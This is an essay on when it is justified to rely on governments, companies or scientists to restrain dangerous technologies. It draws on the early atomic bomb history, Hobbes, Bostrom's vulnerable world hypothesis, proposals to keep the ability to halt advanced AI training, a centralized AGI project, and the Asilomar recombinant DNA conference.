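# When Is Reliance on Powerful Actors to Restrain Technological Risk Justified?

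## What it means to rely on the powerful

Some technologies could do so much harm that people who foresee it look for someone powerful enough to restrain the technology. They may turn to a government, an international body, a leading company or a single person in high office. Physicists did this with nuclear energy, and people now do it with artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they are right to do so is partly a question of knowledge and partly one of politics. An actor with the power to stop a danger can usually cause one too, and outsiders can seldom see clearly what that actor knows or intends. Most of the difficulties arose in the early history of the atomic bomb, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard met nearly all of them within eight years.

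### Szilard and the bomb, 1939–1946

Szilard learned of nuclear fission in January 1939. If a splitting uranium atom released neutrons, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he immediately wanted to keep any such finding from the Germans. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons appeared. Enrico Fermi, working on the same problem at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if one may die of it.

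A month later Szilard and Walter Zinn, using a gram of radium rented with $2,000 of borrowed money, saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. The attempt at secrecy collapsed within weeks. According to the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), leading American and British physicists agreed to it but Joliot refused, apparently because one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. His group published, and Columbia then did too, partly because Rabi believed that the results had already leaked to Illinois. In fact the physicist there who knew of them had promised Szilard to keep quiet, and they had not leaked. Self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later, as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

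By July Szilard had calculated that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction, and he began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He asked Albert Einstein to help him warn the Belgians. On the advice of Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, they instead addressed the warning to President Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939. Roosevelt appointed a committee. Szilard planned to ask it only for the government's "blessing", so that he could raise private money. An army officer on the committee told the physicists that morale, not weapons, won wars. Eugene Wigner replied that, in that case, someone might reconsider the army's budget, and the officer agreed to give them $2,000 for graphite. Months of silence followed. Szilard recalls that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium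 between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

Szilard's one means of pressure was the threat of publication. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper describing the graphite system, and Einstein let the White House know that it would appear unless someone held it up, which led to another meeting. Secrecy took hold that spring. Szilard had been the first to advocate it, but the committee's chairman at one point planned to keep him and Fermi out of a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret.

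The government went on to build the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the weapon was ready, which removed the reason most of the scientists had joined the work. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The seven signatories, including Szilard, proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the confidence needed for any agreement to prevent one.

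The scientists had little say. Their link to the policymakers was a scientific panel attached to the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the scientists' recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). On 21 June (the date given in Wikipedia's *Franck Report*), the committee reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb. A military censor edited the scientists' text in ink, replacing their statement that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone" with a phrase about considerations of military tactics. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

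The one remaining hope was to hand the whole technology to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. In March 1946, American consultants including Oppenheimer worked out a detailed version. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, spreading the plants across countries so that no state gained much if the arrangement broke down. The financier Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations that June. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* identifies enforcement as his one major change. Violators would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe add another change that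 mattered at least as much to Moscow. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up almost nothing and could still withdraw.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. In late December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had no chance of adoption. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written for the Wilson Center using Stalin's files, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe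 call the failure overdetermined, and a better draft seems unlikely to have saved the plan at any point in 1946.

### Reliance without trust

*Reliance* means arranging one's plans so that safety depends on what another actor does, whether or not one trusts that actor. *Restraint* covers preventing, delaying, limiting or policing the development or use of a technology. A *powerful actor* is a state, company, international body or individual able to impose or withhold a technology against the wishes of many others. The American government was a powerful actor in this sense because it could both impose an atomic bomb on others and withhold one from them. Joliot was not, because he could do neither, although he could defeat other physicists' secrecy by publishing his own results.

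In 1939 Szilard wanted American help against a German bomb. By 1945 he wanted to restrain the government that had given that help, and there would have been much less to restrain if his first appeal had failed. Asking a powerful actor for protection can add to the power that later needs restraining, even when nobody acts in bad faith.

The usual starting point for distinguishing trust from reliance is the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). To trust someone is to count on that person's good will, while to rely on someone may be only to count on habit, fear or self-interest. Shoppers who have stopped trusting strangers not to poison the food may still buy it, because they rely on the security guards to frighten poisoners off. Baier writes that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his walks, would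 have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have let them down.

Later writers often shorten this to the claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal. The philosophical paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* reasonably objects that betrayal requires a commitment to be loyal, and that a goalkeeper whose defender misses the ball feels only let down. The paper also discusses soldiers who surrender while fairly sure that the enemy will shoot them. Having no better option, they stake their lives on people they distrust, and much reliance on governments is of this sort.

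Baier also notes that a trusted person can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant it kindly. Some of the Chicago scientists could have said that Hiroshima exceeded their trust in the same way, since they had worked to forestall Germany. But Baier suggests that proper trust also requires the trusted party to have had some chance to accept or refuse it on those terms. In Szilard's account of 1939 and 1940, nobody in Washington accepts any limit on what the weapon would be for, so the limit the scientists relied on existed mainly in their own minds.

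Russell Hardin's account is cooler and fits institutions better. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced by the records-research project InterPARES Trust, he holds that I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously because you value continuing our relationship. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises the objection that this describes only reliability, since an employer may treat his staff well for a reason that would appal them if they knew it. Another paper, *Finding Trust in Government*, argues against Hardin that citizens can trust a government even when they cannot calculate its officials' interests. Both objections to his account of trust may be sound. But for someone deciding whether to depend on an actor, Hardin identifies the right question, which is whether the actor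 will go on needing those who depend on it. The government needed Szilard's silence and his calculations in 1940, but by June 1945 the scientists had delivered most of what it wanted from them.

Relying on a powerful actor can be reasonable even without trust, if the actor's incentives or constraints are dependable enough. It can also be foolish to rely on a trusted actor that means well but does not understand the danger.

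### Three questions

Does the actor know enough? Will it act on what it knows? Can anyone correct it if it does not?

The first two follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for trusting anyone, which are competence and willingness. The third concerns what happens when one of those fails. Monitoring and constraining an actor can make people safer, but the more closely they do it, the less they can be said to trust the actor. This hardly matters with a plumber, but with a government that has a new weapon, most people would give up some trust for a working *check*, an arrangement that lets one actor discover, block, punish or reverse what another does.

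People answer with two kinds of reasons. *Epistemic grounds* concern what an actor knows and what others can know about that actor. *Political grounds* concern incentives, legitimacy, accountability and the abuse of power. The colonel who put morale above weapons gave Szilard an epistemic reason for doubt, and censorship gave him a political one. The two are easy to confuse because actors who do not understand often behave the same way as actors who do not care.

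Powerful actors are not always the best informed, either. Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and by Zaidi and Dafoe's account the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. But the scientists' expertise in physics does not seem to have made them equally good judges of everything that followed from it. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, and Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though how far the bombs caused the surrender is a separate question.

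Szilard had a little power to correct officials in 1940, when he could threaten to publish. In 1945 he could write a secret report, but officials could read it and carry on as before.

### Compared with what?

Anyone who declines to rely on one actor to restrain a dangerous technology is relying on something else, perhaps a rival actor, secrecy, distance or luck. Reliance on an actor is therefore justified when the available evidence supports it better than reliance on whatever would take its place.

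The Franck Report illustrates the method by going through the substitutes for international control one at a time. Secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, since the basic science was common knowledge. A monopoly of uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, would almost certainly find its own ore. A larger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened enemy to try one. The only alternative the report considered effective was to scatter the country's cities and industry until no area of 500 square miles was worth destroying, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult. International control looked attractive by comparison. The report also recognized that this ranking could change. If the chance of agreement was slight, it said, even a harmless demonstration of the bomb might be against the country's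 interest, because it would start the arms race sooner.

In 1946, the American and Soviet governments made the same kind of comparison but reached a different conclusion. Each preferred its own bombs to an authority it did not control. This was also a form of reliance, because each side depended on the other's fear of retaliation. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stock of nuclear weapons at more than 10,000 by 1959.

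A decision to rely on a powerful actor can be reasonable even if it rests on a mistake about the alternative. Szilard turned to Washington because he thought the likely alternative was a German bomb, and the scientists feared one until the end of the war in Europe, though the German programme had not in fact progressed far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is *justified*, because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is *well-grounded*, because the trusted party is trustworthy. Reliance needs the same distinction. Szilard's choice in 1939 was reasonable given what he could know, and a bad outcome does not make it unreasonable. But the case suggests that people who cite an emergency to justify reliance should keep checking that the emergency still exists.

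### Many hands and few

Much also depends on how many people could cause the harm. At the start of 1939, the danger was knowledge that a physicist could obtain in an afternoon with $2,000. Making a bomb, however, took large quantities of ore and very large plants, so Franck and colleagues thought that resident inspectors at the mines might be enough to control it. Within a few years, the danger from the same technology had shifted from something many people could cause to something only a few strong states could.

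Whether a stronger protector reduces the danger depends on who could cause the catastrophe. If many people could cause it, a protector has to be able to reach all of them, and a weak government is part of the problem. This worry motivates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis of a *vulnerable world*, in which some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. If only a few strong actors could cause it, the possible protectors are the same actors who pose the threat, and strengthening one of them may increase the danger. People who agree on every fact about how governments behave can therefore still disagree about relying on them, because they have different catastrophes in mind.

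It is hard to say whether the danger from AI lies mainly with many actors or with a few powerful ones. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that, compared with early nuclear weapons, AI is developed mostly by private companies and has lower barriers to entry, and that AI work is harder to verify from outside and its supply chain harder to control. These differences suggest that many actors could develop AI. Yet a few companies and states can still build or buy far more of it than anyone else, so a plan that deals with the danger from many actors may leave the danger from a few untouched or make it worse, and vice versa.

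## The case for a strong central authority

People who expect danger from many actors often conclude that somebody must be strong enough to control them all. Thomas Hobbes made the general case for such a power in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I during the English Civil War. Bostrom made a similar case about dangerous inventions in 2019, and some writers on AI now make similar arguments.

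### Why nobody can disarm first

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from a rough equality between people. The weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others, so nobody is safe through strength alone. When two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the sensible precaution is to attack first. A few people who enjoy conquest for its own sake are enough to make this necessary, because their neighbours, who would otherwise be content with modest bounds, cannot survive for long by only defending themselves.

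People would be safer if they all gave up the right to do whatever they judged necessary for their own protection. Hobbes thinks it is rational for each person to be willing to do so, but only "when others are so too". Anyone who disarmed alone would "expose himself to prey", which nobody is bound to do. Promises are not enough, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Alliances are not enough either. A few extra men can allow the other side to defeat a small alliance, and a large one falls apart once its common enemy has gone. Hobbes concludes that people should all agree with one another to hand their power to one man or one assembly. Each can then safely disarm, because the sovereign will punish anyone who does not.

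Hobbes also thought that this power must be undivided and unlimited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, he reasoned that subjects who could decide for themselves whether the ruler had overstepped a limit would disagree and end up fighting, and that a judge set over the ruler would need another judge in turn. Yet he also held that subjects have no duty to obey a ruler who no longer protects them. Somebody has to decide when protection has ended, and if each subject decides, it is unclear whether people ever left the condition they were trying to escape.

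One can accept the first half of this argument without the second. To make disarming safe, a power must be able to find and punish those who cheat, but it might do that within a narrow field. Baruch's plan attempted this only for atomic energy, and it ran into Hobbes's problem because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first.

Hobbes noticed that rulers have no common power above them and stand like gladiators, with "their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another". He found this tolerable because rulers who prepared for war kept their subjects at work and spared them the misery of living without government. His argument was reasonable when rulers had forts and cannon, but it is much less reassuring when they have thermonuclear missiles.

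### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

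In his main illustration, Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If Roosevelt closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and shoot people for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. Physics makes real nuclear bombs far harder to build, but nobody planned it that way.

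The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. In its exact form, it holds that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He gives that condition three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
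- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Actors have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The first would mean about 1.2 billion deaths today and, as a share of humanity, is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the remedies, and something well short of extinction might be.

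Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could have this effect. In a *Type-1* vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage they could do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, but civilization would probably last only a few years if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions.

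In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, some powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because its submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived fairly well, and mutual fear could have pushed both towards war.

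In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive than the real one, in which emissions would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. A *Type-0* vulnerability is a matter of bad luck, because the technology carries a hidden risk and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it. One example would be a physics experiment that converted the earth into "strange matter". Physicists put the chance of that at practically nothing, but such calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

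### Why lesser measures fall short

Giving up technology altogether would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This delays the danger but does not remove it where defence remains harder than attack.

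Secrecy fails when other people can rediscover the secret, and control of materials fails when the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence works on most people, but not on those who do not mind being caught. Caution helps with Type-0 risks if the first actor to reach the technology is cautious and less careful actors do not follow close behind. It helps much less when rivals are racing, and does almost nothing to stop a determined murderer.

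Bostrom estimates that making people less murderous, enough to halve the number of would-be destroyers, might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a future technology. It might take thousands, each destroying a city, or just one. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of four tenfold bands (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on up to 10,000). Halving the number of would-be destroyers shifts it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a band, which would prevent devastation in only 0.3/4 of cases, or about 7.5 per cent.

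That leaves the two gaps in the default condition. Type-1 dangers require preventive policing, with enough surveillance for states to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Type-2a dangers require global governance, since a state with perfect control of its own territory may still launch a first strike. Most Type-2b dangers also require global governance. Dangerous emissions build up slowly, and states can punish polluters afterwards, but somebody has to make every state take part. Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance. If a single malicious person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that declined to watch its citizens would put all the others at risk. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that declined out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

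### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, though this is a guess. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion, so one in a million is about 8,200 people. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would miss 82. If each of the 82 destroyed a city, the result would be horrifying but would perhaps not end civilization. If each started a pandemic, stopping 99 per cent would be hardly better than stopping none. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,200, the police could have at most about a one in 800,000 chance of missing each person, assuming the cases are independent.

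Bostrom illustrates such policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that continuously uploads video and audio. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby, and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

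He says that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on whether one converts national incomes into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries and so gives a larger world total. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) provides both totals, with projections for 2026.

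| Year | Cost at $140 a head | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

When Bostrom published, the claim held only at purchasing power parity. It now holds at market exchange rates too, although $140 also buys less than it did. Market rates seem the fairer test for cameras and computing, which sell at world prices, while parity suits local officers' wages. The larger uncertainty is the $140 itself, which Bostrom supposes rather than estimates. One officer paid $14,000 a year would use up the budget for a hundred people, so software would have to do nearly all the watching.

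Besides costing money, prevention could mean imprisoning innocent people. Bostrom mentions a cruder policy for a world without full monitoring, locking up anyone who has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, as judged by unreliable indicators. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would be 820,000 innocent prisoners.

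### A reason, not a verdict

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which he weighs roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves the overall assessment to others and says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well.

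He does name the main ones. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or leave dissenters unable to hide from an intolerant majority. A world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

Bostrom concedes that better domestic surveillance may make dangers from states worse. The bloodiest wars in history depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom finds it equally plausible that, without reliable ways to settle international disputes, stronger policing at home would tend to create or worsen Type-2a dangers. He also notes that a ruler with an automated police force and robot workers would have less to fear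 from killing his own people. The case for watching individuals therefore cannot simply be extended to a world where governments are the most likely destroyers. Bostrom's remedy for that world is global governance, but for the purposes of his hypothesis he would accept it from a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency, which will not reassure anyone who regards that superpower as the main danger.

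The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that anyone who looks for neglected benefits of governance should look just as hard for neglected harms. He also said he had seen no data series in which small groups grow steadily more destructive, and he worried that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of such a trend is weak evidence against a sudden discovery, which need not follow any trend. But without one, the probability of a black ball is largely a matter of judgement, and the strength of Bostrom's reason depends on that probability.

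Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Bostrom points out that a blogger might explain tomorrow how to turn some published result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, with several independent parties needed to turn it on. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. But he argues that it might still be less risky than a worse system built in a panic. For the near term he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine.

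### Keeping the option to restrain AI

The same problem of timing motivates a recent argument about AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments would still be able to halt the most advanced AI if they decided to. He proposes preserving the ability to stop, whether or not stopping is justified today.

Barnett assumes a regime in which states prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. They would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each state would let others verify that it complied, because a state that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its rivals. Hobbes also made disarming conditional on others doing the same, but he relied on a sovereign where this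 regime relies on inspectors. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks enforcement might also require military force in extreme cases.

The regime focuses on training because it is the easiest stage to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the top openly released systems. They are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants to prevent the training of any model that could cause a catastrophe, help build one that could, or be modified into such a model.

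He describes four groups of developments that could close the window: chips spread too widely to track, limits on training stop being effective, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics makes restraint impossible. He judges some of these reversible, including the lobbying power of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection. He considers others almost impossible to undo, such as the release of a dangerous model or progress in algorithms. Estimates of that progress range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability. At the slow rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. At the fast rate, it would need fewer than 30 in two years, and inspectors would have to find hardware small enough to fit in a cupboard.

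Nobody can say in advance which step will be the last reversible one, so Barnett recommends acting early. He says governments should locate existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, fund better monitoring devices, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities, while Washington and Beijing should begin sharing information. He thinks the cost of these measures is relatively small at present.

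The argument about irreversibility is strong. A government can stop tracking chips if the fear proves exaggerated, but it cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers. However, the recommendations have a political drawback that Barnett does not account for. He would limit small buyers' purchases of chips and have them rent computing from large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to find, but it would also make everyone else more dependent on the companies that own the data centres, some of which build leading models themselves. Yet he lists the growing influence of AI companies among the things that could make restraint impossible.

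### A single government project

A more drastic idea is for one government to take over the most advanced work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what such a project would need, without taking a position on whether it should exist. One consideration in its favour is security, since the research organization RAND found that private companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. The paper suggests in a footnote that the Defense Production Act might let the president effectively ban rival projects by monopolizing the necessary computing power, though lawyers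 contest this.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if the project is not cautious and secure enough, it "may do more damage to national security than the status quo." Most of her proposals would give people inside the project ways to stop it. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of each new model. Auditors would work separately from the people who manage the risks, and dissenting staff could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The project would also prepare plans for responding to an internal power grab.

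These safeguards would give doubters inside the project the power to halt it, which Szilard lacked in 1945. But the government that owns the project would also appoint the people who check it, and it would badly want the results. The Commission proposed its programme as a race, and Bostrom says a race to build superhuman AI may be a real case of a Type-2a danger, in which a developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Merging the American companies into one project would end the race among them, but it could easily speed up the race with China. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the United States should try to keep autocracies from dominating the world through AI, but she also wants the project's leaders to remain free to give up the race and turn to diplomacy if they find that nobody can build such a system safely.

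## The case for relying on those who build the technology

A government that took over AI would still need the people who know how to build it, and some people would rather rely on those builders directly. They give three reasons. First, builders know the most about a technology, so they see its dangers before others do. Second, if the technology is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to lead than reckless ones. Third, whoever leads can set norms for others and give them time to prepare. These reasons are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others. A company might notice a danger first and still be no more careful than its rivals, or it might be very careful but have nobody copy it.

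### The biologists' pause

The usual example of builders restraining themselves comes from genetics. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. A graduate student from Berg's laboratory described the plan at a workshop that June, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) gives the fullest account. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, when it issued its rules in 1976.

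Joining DNA from different sources, to make what biologists call *recombinant DNA*, soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and it turned to Berg. He met six other scientists in April 1974, and in July they published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting.

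About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. By then the main question was how recombinant DNA research could safely resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) answered in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

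| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
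| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, bacteria rigorously tested for inability to spread |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | None considered adequate, so scientists should wait |

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, championed the most inventive safeguard, which was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive if they escaped, so that safety would not depend entirely on physical barriers and careful lab work. Berg and colleagues thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They called all their risk ratings provisional, to be raised or lowered as evidence came in.

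Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people opposed the statement, among them James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 and did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978.

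The episode supports the claim that builders see dangers first. Outsiders could hardly have objected to Berg's experiment in 1971, since they did not know that anyone could do it. But the biologists knew much more about joining DNA than about how the resulting organisms would behave in a gut or a sewer. When one panel presented its proposed rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist with experience of epidemics, asked members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. Fredrickson reports that the members rather sheepishly admitted having too little experience. Berg and colleagues wrote that people who made recombinant DNA did not generally study how bacteria survive in the wild, and would need help from those who did.

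Competition also affected what builders did with their knowledge. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share some potentially hazardous hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who had recently become director of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand over the viruses. Lewis supplied them the next month. The NIH later made recipients sign an agreement, which some did not keep.

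### Who was not in the room

Berg chose the guests at Asilomar, mostly for their expertise in the research. Critics say this allowed scientists to define the problem as one they could solve themselves. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, said in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

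Other questions had already dropped out of the discussion. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) recounts a 1971 summer school in Sicily where young Europeans argued with Berg until midnight about the ethics of engineering human beings. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. Cobb also notes that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from Asilomar.

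The 1975 Asilomar conference lasted three and a half days and could not cover everything. It understandably set aside human genetic engineering, which was a more distant prospect than an infected technician. The failure to address biological weapons is harder to defend. Air locks and weakened bacteria protect the public only if the experimenter wants to contain the organism, so the whole scheme depended on researchers meaning well.

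Citizens got their say the following year in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory of the second-strictest type in the NIH guidelines, and advertised a public meeting about it in the classified pages of the local paper without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article. He was not neutral, since he enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that he also represented people who lived beside their workplaces and had long suffered from their pollution. Activists warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told the Harvard delegation at the hearings to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room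 did not know their abbreviations.

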